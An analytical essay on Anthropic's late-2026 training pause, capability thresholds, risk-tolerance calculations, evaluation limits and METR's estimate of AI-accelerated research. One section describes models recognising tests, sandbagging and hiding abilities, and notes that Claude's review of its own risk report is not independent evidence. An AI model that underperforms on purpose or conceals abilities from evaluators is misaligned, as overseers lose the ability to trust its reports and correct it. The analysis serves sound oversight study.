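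The pause is still evidence against the bleakest view of competition, that no company can hold back alone. Anthropic had chosen the delay by late October, shortly before it listed on the stock market, when it had strong reason to impress investors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay could halve it. It was also Anthropic's second such delay in a year. The company held its Mythos model back from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that this had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

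Investors did not obviously object. The shares rose early on the day of the announcement and extended their gains, closing 15.9 per cent higher at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because index funds had to buy that day and the prospectus had already disclosed a delay. Nolan also mentions rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. We can conclude at most that a six-week delay did not make the share price collapse.

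Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a weak source because it reposts commentary. The releases show that a strong rival was moving quickly while Anthropic was delaying, but they came before Anthropic's announcement, so they do not show that Google took advantage of it.

OpenAI, which had made costly pauses of its own that year, published a statement on the same day as Amodei's essay. The statement asked every frontier laboratory to join OpenAI in committing never to build superintelligence if doing so meant losing control of it. Tech Trenches noted that the statement gave no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. In September OpenAI had quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. Rivals have so far copied each other's statements and procedures more readily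 than each other's training delays.

Anthropic's policy did not clearly require the November pause, and Amodei presented the measures as voluntary steps towards the law he wanted. The measures may also have been a response to critics. Nolan reported that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared days before the listing that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of the listing.

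A binding commitment is most useful when a company would prefer not to keep it. Anthropic itself chose when to pause, for how long and on which model, so the pause shows only that the company will accept a delay it considers tolerable. This is consistent with its reasoning in February, when it said that it could not promise to hold back regardless of what its rivals did, but did not say that it would never hold back. A company that dislikes binding itself can still be cautious for long periods, but may become less cautious when a rival catches up or its money runs short.

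The pause also fails Hubinger's test. Under version 2.2, training would have stopped at a stated level of ability and resumed once Anthropic had met a written security standard. In November 2026 no published threshold triggered the delay, and it was to end when Anthropic was satisfied. In January, outsiders would have no agreed standard for judging whether the company had resumed too early.

The old promise to stop survives only as a sentence in Amodei's essay. He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he adds, "we would stop". thezvi found no explanation of how the company would discover that it was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite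 pause if every developer joined it. If the answer is no, competition explains only part of Anthropic's refusal to promise a pause, and better verification between rivals would not lead it to promise one.

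## How would one know that a threshold is set too high?

A company could keep every promise in its responsible scaling policy and still expose the public to too much danger because its thresholds were too high. A capability threshold is too high if a model can stay below it, and so go without stronger safeguards, while adding more risk than society would accept. A threshold is too low if a company has to pay for safeguards on a model that would have been acceptable without them.

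One cannot tell from a threshold's wording alone whether it is set too high or too low. The risk from a model that can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen depends on how many people would try to misuse it, how often they would succeed and how many others they would kill. Someone must also decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

### From a risk tolerance to a capability threshold

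Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish a limit on what a model can do from a limit on risk itself, which they call a risk threshold (also known as a risk tolerance). One of their examples is a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Such a rule targets the harm directly, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from an AI model. A model's abilities are easier to test, but they are only a rough guide to danger, which also depends on factors such as the number of attackers and the state of society's defences.

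Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommend deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to harm, and sets the threshold at the level of capability where the risk would exceed the limit. The same model should show which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit. A complete risk model is extremely difficult to build for a technology with so many uses, so Koessler and her colleagues suggest starting with a few main scenarios.

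In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster, not how likely it was to do so, and pointed out that this can make thresholds too strict. Anthropic found one such threshold in its own policy. According to the change log of version 3.4, the company had concluded by October 2024 that the level of autonomous ability it first chose did not require ASL-3 safeguards. But a company that ignores likelihood can just as easily miss a threshold that is too lax.

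*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a measure of how well the safeguards work. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the required strength of the safeguards then determines the third. In the paper's fictional example, a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The company must then protect the model's weights to security level 3 to keep the chance of the model causing $500 million of economic damage below 1 per cent a year.

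Campos and colleagues also suggest choosing the test by asking experts which hacking tasks a model must be able to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. A score on those tasks would give some indication of risk, which an ordinary benchmark score does not. They admit that these numerical links between ability and risk are still hard to establish.

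### A worked example

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose that 100 people or groups a year try to kill at least 1,000 people with a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The yearly risk of a successful attack is then about 0.1 per cent. If a new model without safeguards makes each attacker five times as likely to succeed, it raises the yearly risk by 0.4 percentage points, to 0.5 per cent.

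Suppose also that society will accept at most 0.01 percentage points of added risk a year from this model. Safeguards must then remove 0.39 of the 0.4 points, or 97.5 per cent of the added risk. In general, the share they must remove is 1 − T ÷ (N × p × (u − 1)), where N is the number of attackers, p is each attacker's chance of success, u is the uplift and T is the most added risk society will accept.

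The same calculation gives a threshold of 1.1, because a model without safeguards reaches the tolerance when it makes attackers 1.1 times as likely to succeed. If the company set its threshold at fivefold uplift, a model with an uplift of 4.9 would need no stronger safeguards, even though it would add 0.39 points, 39 times the tolerance. That threshold would be far too high even if the company tested every model perfectly and followed its policy exactly.

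The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Risk added each year without safeguards | Share that safeguards must remove | Uplift that uses up the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.4 points | 97.5% | 1.1 times |
| 10 attackers | 0.04 points | 75% | 2 times |
| 1,000 attackers | About 4 points | About 99.75% | 1.01 times |
| Each attacker has a 1 in 10 million chance | 0.004 points | None | 11 times |
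| The model only doubles the chance of success | 0.1 points | 90% | 1.1 times |
| Tolerance of 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 75% | 2 times |
| Tolerance of 0.0001 points | 0.4 points | 99.975% | 1.001 times |
| The model also doubles the number of attackers | 0.9 points | About 98.9% | Exceeded even with no uplift |

Safeguards may let through a quarter of the added risk if there are 10 attackers, but only 1 part in 400 if there are 1,000. Estimates of these quantities could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so a company that published a single figure such as 97.5 per cent would be claiming to know far more than it did.

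But the calculation can still show whether a threshold is too high, because it gives the values at which the conclusion would change. With the other figures unchanged, a threshold of fivefold uplift would be low enough only if there were no more than two attackers a year, or if each attacker's chance were no better than 1 in 4 million. Anyone defending that threshold would have to argue for one of those claims, or for some combination of smaller changes. Such claims are easier to debate than the exact size of the risk, and intelligence agencies may know something about the number of attackers. If nearly every plausible set of figures leads to the same conclusion, the uncertainty about each figure matters much less.

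A filter that blocks 97.5 per cent of dangerous requests doesn't necessarily remove 97.5 per cent of the risk. An attacker who made 40 independent attempts would get past it at least once about 64 per cent of the time. But an attacker who needs many answers in a row, and loses the account after a few blocked requests, might find the same filter very hard to beat. The refusal rate doesn't directly measure the filter's effect on attacks, so a company has to estimate it.

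The tolerance also has to cover every danger and every developer. Campos and colleagues compare it to a budget, in which a developer that wants its model to be good at coding might set aside a larger share for cyberattacks. In the example, five developers that each used the full 0.01 points would together use 0.05 points. Society would have to set a combined limit and divide it among them.

### What other industries accept

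Regulators in other dangerous industries often publish the risk they will accept. Koessler and colleagues collected the figures in the table below.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, United States | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| Nuclear power, United Kingdom | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
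| Transport of dangerous substances, United Kingdom | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

These limits use different units, so they are easy to misread. Campos and colleagues convert the aviation limit into one catastrophic failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year, the same rate would mean one such failure every 20 years. Similarly, 1,000 sites that each had a 1 in a billion chance of a disaster would together have a 1 in a million chance. A model used worldwide is more like a fleet than a single aircraft, so the very strict limits for individual sites may be the wrong comparison.

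Whether a limit is too high also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators used to set separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast), each at 30 in a million. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. If an AI company stated separate tolerances for biological weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage, each would likewise have to be stricter than its tolerance for all catastrophes combined.

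Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving, and American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal. Few weighed costs and benefits systematically. The British and Swiss limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000, so other industries do not supply one correct number for AI. But these limits show that an authority can publish a number and let outsiders argue with it. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance for AI through a democratic process, because in aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, decides how often a catastrophic failure may happen.

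### How Anthropic's first thresholds compared

In *Responsible Scaling* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared Anthropic's 2023 policy with guidance the British government published in October 2023. Of the 27 practices in the guidance, they focused on seven that they considered essential. They praised Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready, but concluded that its thresholds probably allowed more risk than other industries accept.

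They drew on a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people or more, roughly the minimum for a catastrophic harm under Anthropic's policy. The highest frequency that regulators would tolerate ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year, and the level they considered broadly acceptable was usually a hundred times lower. A British safety regulator set the loosest limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter, though the International Maritime Organization still uses the old figure for some purposes. The strictest limit comes from the Czech Republic and may be unrealistic for many of the facilities it covers.

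Anthropic had tentatively said that its ASL-4 level would begin when AI became "the primary source" of risk in a major area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that AI would pose as much risk as everything else combined. They cited a 2017 estimate that put the annual chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people, without help from AI, above 1 per cent. A model would therefore have to add about 1 percentage point to the annual risk before it reached ASL-4, which is 100 times the loosest limit in the survey.

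This comparison is harsh in one respect, because Anderson-Samways and colleagues applied the limits to a model's risk before safeguards, while limits in other industries normally apply to the risk that remains after safety measures. A model just below ASL-4 would already have needed ASL-3 safeguards. If those removed 99 per cent of a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the remaining 0.01 per cent would just meet the loosest limit. If they removed only 90 per cent, the remaining risk would be ten times that limit.

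The argument is more convincing for the lower threshold. A model reached ASL-3 if it caused a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse, and below that level it needed only basic protections. If the yearly risk without AI is 1 per cent, a model that raises it by a hundredth adds 0.01 percentage points, which few people would call significant. But the 1 per cent estimate is uncertain, and the historical record is a weak test of it, because even if it were correct, there would be a 60 per cent chance of 50 years passing without such an attack.

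Anderson-Samways and colleagues also objected to measuring the danger of AI relative to other dangers. If advances in biotechnology raised the risk without AI to 10 per cent a year, AI would have to add another 10 percentage points before ASL-4 applied. A company could also choose whichever estimate of the background risk suited it. They recommended an absolute limit on the risk that a model adds. Koessler and colleagues illustrated the difference by noting that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

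Anthropic's policy now meets some of these objections. In version 3.4, no threshold requires AI to become the main source of danger in a field before it applies. The policy separates known from novel weapons, and for novel ones it compares a model with a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Risk Reports also have to state residual risk in absolute terms. But the table of thresholds has no separate row for cyberattacks, although the think tank had asked for separate limits on biological and cyber misuse. None of the table's four rows gives a probability of harm.

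### What the current wording leaves below the threshold

In version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. In the worked example, a model that made attackers 1.5 times as likely to succeed would add five times the tolerable risk, yet a company could honestly believe that this help was not significant. Anthropic's threshold could therefore be too high, but outsiders can't tell from the wording alone, because nobody outside the company knows how large an increase it has in mind.

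The threshold for novel weapons is further from ordinary misuse because it requires that a well-funded team be able to complete the whole process, from design to release, with the model in place of a leading specialist. In another invented example, the process has four stages and the team has a 1 in 10 chance of completing each, which makes 1 in 10,000 overall. A model that raised three of those chances to 1 in 2 but didn't help with the fourth would raise the overall chance to 1 in 80. The team would be 125 times as likely to succeed, but it still could not rely on the model for the whole process.

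Anthropic might still decide that such a model met the threshold, since the policy lists the stages only "as relevant". The model would also keep the ASL-3 protections that come with the lower threshold, and might lack only the wider coverage that Anthropic promises for novel weapons.

The policy also sets a high bar for what counts as catastrophic harm. In 2023 Anthropic gave thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as examples of a catastrophe. In version 3.4 the term refers generally to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For novel weapons, Anthropic has in mind consequences at least comparable to COVID-19's, which killed about seven million people by official counts. A new pathogen that could kill 100,000 people would be one of the worst weapons ever made, but it would probably not meet that description.

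A policy on catastrophic risk can reasonably leave out smaller harms, and Anthropic says that its usage policy and other documents cover some of them. But a company that considers only larger disasters should set a lower limit on their probability. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommend lowering the tolerated probability in proportion to the number of deaths. If the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit for seven million would be 1 in 70 million. No existing test of an AI model could show that its risk was that low, so a developer would have to rely on the strength of its safeguards or admit that it could not show it met the limit.

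The threshold for automated research measures how fast AI improves, not the harm that might follow. Anthropic says that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they only kept progress on its existing trend, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without them. This is a sensible way to detect runaway acceleration, but a company could come to depend on its models for most of its research while its overall pace stayed the same. It would then have to rely on the separate threshold for misaligned AI to detect the risk of sabotage.

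One can also judge whether Anthropic's safeguards match the danger by comparing them with its recommendations for the whole industry. If those recommendations describe what would keep catastrophic risk reliably low, then, as thezvi observes, anything less is not enough. Anthropic's promises on automated research fall short of these recommendations. One company cannot make the whole industry safe, but Anthropic could still say how much risk it would accept from its own models.

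### Is this risk management done wrong?

Campos and colleagues argue that AI companies have left out the foundation of risk management. They say the companies state no clear risk tolerance, do not estimate risk even partly in numbers, and have no systematic way to look for dangers they have not yet thought of. The companies gave no clear reason for departing from established practice. Anthropic had promised to keep risk at an acceptable level, but in early 2025 Campos and colleagues found that no developer had explicitly said what level it would accept. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25 per cent on risk tolerance, but the two findings are not independent, because SaferAI produced those scores and Campos and most of his co-authors worked there.

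If a company doesn't state how much risk it will tolerate, risk can rise with each new model and safeguards can become less adequate without any single release breaking the policy. A company that releases a dangerous model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes down a number. Campos and colleagues complain that outsiders can rarely work out what that level is. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that the risk is acceptable once it has seen the results.

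A risk estimate given in words can cover very different probabilities. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have one severe kind of hidden misalignment, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did. If the first phrase means 1 per cent and the second 60 per cent, there is a 0.4 per cent chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards would fail to contain it, which is 40 times the tolerance in the worked example. If "very unlikely" instead means 0.01 per cent and the second figure is still 60 per cent, the chance is 0.004 per cent, less than half the tolerance. The real chance of catastrophe would be lower in both cases, because a misaligned model might never attempt one, but a reader cannot tell from the words which result is closer to Anthropic's view.

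Many people who work on these policies reply that nobody can estimate the probabilities. Koessler and colleagues take this objection seriously. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst disasters are rare by nature. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about possible attackers. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests support the objection, since they made it hard to use thresholds as clear red lines, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reviews the stages of standard risk management and finds unsolved problems specific to advanced AI.

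Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s, when too few reactor accidents had happened to measure a failure rate. They estimated how often individual parts would fail and combined the results. But they understood how a reactor worked, and nobody understands a large AI model nearly as well. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust any single estimate, but a weaker reason not to state a tolerance, because a company can decide how much risk to accept before it knows how much risk there is.

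False precision is a more serious worry. If a company may release a model only when the estimated risk is below 0.01 per cent, its staff have a strong reason to produce an estimate just under that limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could take advantage of uncertain estimates and that a number would make the result look more credible. They suggest having different assessors estimate the separate stages of an attack, so that no one person can control the overall estimate, and letting regulators check the work. A company that wants to release a model could also abuse a verbal scale by calling the risk "low", which critics will find harder to dispute than a number with its assumptions set out.

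Low thresholds also have drawbacks. In the worked example, a model that raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth would already need special safeguards. A good textbook or a search engine might help an attacker as much, yet society doesn't require such safeguards for either. Either people accept more risk from useful information than the example assumes, or they have never thought the question through.

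Safeguards also burden legitimate users. Suppose people send a model 10 million questions about biology, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter blocks 97.5 per cent of the malicious questions and 0.5 per cent of the others. It would stop about 98 malicious questions and 50,000 harmless ones, some of them from people working on vaccines. These figures are invented too, but any filter for a rare danger will have the same problem. A lower threshold extends the filter to weaker models, which are less dangerous but may have just as many legitimate users.

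These drawbacks are a reason to choose the tolerance carefully, and a company that ignores the benefits of its models will set its thresholds too low. Version 3.4 does not specify how Anthropic should compare benefits with risks, or set a level of risk that no benefit could justify. Shipping regulators faced a similar problem. They used figures from aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death, and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific discoveries.

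They propose using an estimate of risk to inform decisions alongside tests of ability, rather than a rule that stops a model whenever a number is too high. A result above the limit could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. Many industries also use two limits. Above the higher one, the risk is unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. Between the two, the company must reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

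Two limits would suit AI better than one, because a company would only have to show which band its model was in. The British limits for nuclear power differ by a factor of 100, so an estimate wrong by a factor of five will often still put a plant in the right band. Estimates of AI risk may be wrong by much more, especially for novel weapons. If the plausible range of risk for a model extended above the higher limit, the company would need more evidence or stronger safeguards before it could claim that the risk was tolerable.

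## Can tests show that a threshold has been crossed?

A company starts applying stronger safeguards when it concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, which may be long after the crossing. Suppose a company sets a threshold at the ability to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and the length of the tasks its models can complete doubles every four months. If the company notices the crossing six months late, its models can by then complete tasks that take about 113 hours. The public is no better protected than if the company had set the threshold at 113 hours and had perfect tests.

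### What testers can miss

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have brought out its full ability. Suppose a model gets a difficult step right in 20 per cent of attempts. It will usually fail if testers let it try once, but if they let it try ten times and keep the best answer, it will succeed about 89 per cent of the time. An attacker who can recognise a good answer and has time to keep asking will get the higher success rate.

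Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests lacked such basic techniques, but said it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. It may have been right, but it could only find out how much those tests had missed by running stronger ones.

A reassuring test result should therefore only partly reduce a company's concern that its model has crossed a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company sees a 30 per cent chance of this before testing, and that its test misses 40 per cent of dangerous models but never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 15 per cent.

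Other tests become too easy. Companies often use quick tests to rule out danger, since a model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses would not be much help in making one. Once models answer nearly all the questions correctly, the test is saturated and can neither rule out danger nor establish it, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. By August 2026, Anthropic's clearest evaluations of its models' research ability had saturated and no longer registered improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company can write harder tests, but that takes experts' time, and models keep improving in the meantime.

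A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. It could act more cautiously, or deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. Better elicitation helps when a model needs more attempts, but may not help when it is trying to fail. Testers can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, or check its reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but a model that hid this well would look like one that had not recognised the test.

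The same Risk Report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well find mistakes that people overlooked, but Claude's opinion is not independent evidence of whether Claude is hiding something.

### A laboratory trial that could not settle the question

Most biology tests consist of questions and answers on a screen, while an attacker would have to grow cells, handle samples and notice when something had gone wrong. Laboratory trials come closer to those conditions. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling steps in making a virus. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core task, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

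These percentages correspond to four of the 77 people in the AI group and five of the 76 in the other group. One more success in the AI group would have made the results almost equal, and three more would have put it clearly ahead. Hong and colleagues also pooled results across tasks, which gave them more successes to compare. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

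That range is too wide to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the earlier example, where 100 attackers a year each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, a model added the most risk society would tolerate when it made them 1.1 times as likely to succeed. An uplift of 0.74 would slightly reduce the risk, because the model would hinder attackers. An uplift of 1.4 would add four times the tolerable risk, and 2.62 would add 16 times. If an attack required three such tasks in a row and the model helped equally with each, the plausible uplift for the whole attack would range from 0.4 to 18.

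A larger trial would help, but perhaps not enough. If AI really doubled a completion rate of 6.6 per cent, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about one time in four by the usual statistical test. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 320 people in each group. For the same chance of detecting a 1.4-fold uplift they would need about 1,600, and for a 1.1-fold uplift about 23,000. No practical trial could show directly whether a model had crossed a threshold that low.

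Hong and colleagues tested models from the middle of 2025. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it had more than tripled by the time the results appeared and grown about sixteenfold by November 2026. That measure mostly reflects work on a computer, so it is weak evidence of how well a model can help someone do physical work in a laboratory. Even so, a result for mid-2025 models cannot show that the models of late 2026 are safe.

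Slow trials may be more useful for checking quick tests than for judging individual models. Researchers could give a quick test to the same models that the novices used and see which scores corresponded to real help in the laboratory. A company could then apply the quick test to later models, as long as those models had not saturated it.

### How large a safety buffer must be

The buffer between a tested model and the threshold has to cover any improvement in models before the company can act on its next test. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. A longer interval can allow better tests but requires a larger buffer.

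According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that models can handle doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 (2^(6/4)) in six months. The table shows how far below a threshold a model would have to be at one test to stay below it until the company could act on the results of the next.

| Situation | Growth in task length before the company can act | Highest safe test result, as a share of the threshold |
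|---|---|---|
| Tests every three months | 1.7 times | 59% |
| Tests every six months | 2.8 times | 35% |
| Tests every six months, then three months to prepare safeguards | 4.8 times | 21% |
| Tests every six months, with task length doubling every two months | 8 times | 12.5% |

With a threshold of 40 hours and tests every six months, the company should start acting when a model can handle tasks of about 14 hours. If it also needs three months to prepare its safeguards, it should start at about 8 hours. These figures assume that the test measures the model's ability correctly, so the company would need a larger margin if elicitation were weak.

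Anthropic's original buffer was a factor of six in effective scale. If scale grew 9 times in a normal year, the company's illustrative rate, the buffer would last almost ten months. If progress doubled in speed, so that scale grew 81 times in a year, the buffer would last less than five months and could run out before the next six-monthly test. Anthropic's threshold for automated research describes such a doubling, so the buffer would be too small when a model crossed that threshold.

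Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in the same revision that lengthened the interval. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but wrote that numerical predictions might become necessary later. By August 2026 it was less sure of smooth progress, and its Risk Report listed possible sudden changes with scale as a further limitation.

The interval between tests matters less if a company also tests each new model when it finishes training, including models it doesn't release. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. All three would fit within one six-month interval, and a company can use such models in its own research without releasing them.

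### What to do when the tests are inconclusive

Because tests often leave doubt, a threshold's effect depends on what the policy requires when the company is unsure. The policy could require safeguards unless the company can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, or only once the company has shown that the model has crossed it.

The better rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let q be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, H the harm from leaving a dangerous model unprotected and C the cost of putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, applying them is better when q is greater than C ÷ (C + H). If H is 19 times C, the company should apply them once the chance exceeds 5 per cent. Waiting until it is 95 per cent sure makes sense only if C is at least 19 times H.

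Adding an unnecessary filter on dangerous biology questions is probably a smaller mistake than leaving out a necessary one. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards while still unsure whether they were required, and OpenAI took the same approach with its High ratings. An unnecessary year-long halt to all training could be a more serious mistake, since it could erase the company's lead and delay useful products.

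The rule also affects how hard a company tries to improve its tests. A company that must apply safeguards unless it can rule out danger has reason to pay for a better test, because a vague one leaves it with expensive safeguards. If it has to apply them only once danger is proven, a vague test saves it money, and it could follow its policy faithfully while learning very little about its models and never having to apply the safeguards.

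The precautionary rule also has a serious weakness. As models improve and quick tests saturate, a company may never again be able to rule out danger, and every new model would then need the safeguards whether or not it was dangerous. This may be acceptable if the safeguards are a small burden. But if the rule requires a halt in development, it would amount to a permanent ban that nobody had openly decided on, and a company would be tempted to call weak evidence conclusive to escape it.

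A policy can reduce this problem by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. If a company can't rule out a crossing, it could start with less burdensome measures, such as closer monitoring and a published safety case, and prepare the more burdensome ones. It would impose a halt only on stronger evidence. Anthropic did something like this when it wrote a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had not found that the model had crossed its research threshold.

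### How Anthropic decided that it had met its research threshold

A company with weak tests may be slow to conclude whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out.

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. It based this judgement partly on a survey of how people used its models. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not support it. METR said that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up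 research before it could fully automate the work.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. The company had therefore made its decision on weaker evidence.

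In its August Risk Report, Anthropic again concluded that it had not met the threshold but wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had seen signs of acceleration in automated research. Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", according to Zinner.

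METR reviewed an unredacted version and thought the public one understated the acceleration. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The threshold is 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 0.03. METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by mid-July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

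#### METR's estimate of the pace

METR's broader investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that this work was separate from that of the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the company's current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae, the finding that the pace had roughly doubled applied to well-defined tasks, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

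The main measure was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published lower estimates, which thezvi reports as at least 1.5 in the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's findings, and about 1.7 in the one on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

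METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Its best guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though with great uncertainty. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an account of the findings for general readers, that other factors, such as a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough, might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

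Figures for individual productivity were much higher but less reliable. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. Anthropic likewise warned that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstated the true gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts even a fourfold gain, if that means AI is as useful as making every technical employee work four times as fast.

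Large individual gains can fit with a modest change overall. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes about 1.85 times as fast. The unchanged half might consist of waiting for experiments to run or deciding which ones are worth running. A company that set its threshold by productivity surveys would therefore get a very different answer from one that measured the pace of progress.

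METR's estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But the estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

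Besides a doubled pace of progress, Anthropic's policy requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and that continuing the trend seem likely to bring still faster progress. METR's estimate of 80 per cent would satisfy the condition on automation, and its finding on obstacles gives some support to the condition on further progress. But the range for the pace runs from well below double to well above it. Anthropic would have had to act on this evidence if its rule were to act unless it could rule out a crossing, but it could have waited if the rule required proof.

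#### The share-offering filings

Anthropic revised its public position twice in about two weeks, in documents for its stock-market listing. Zinner, whose newsletter credits a bot as co-author, compared the versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

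Other outlets partly support this account. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) confirms that Anthropic amended its registration on 10 November but does not mention the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that draws on Gizmodo, describes the same change between the two November versions. The evidence that Anthropic treated the threshold as met is fairly good, though the exact wording depends on Zinner's quotation.

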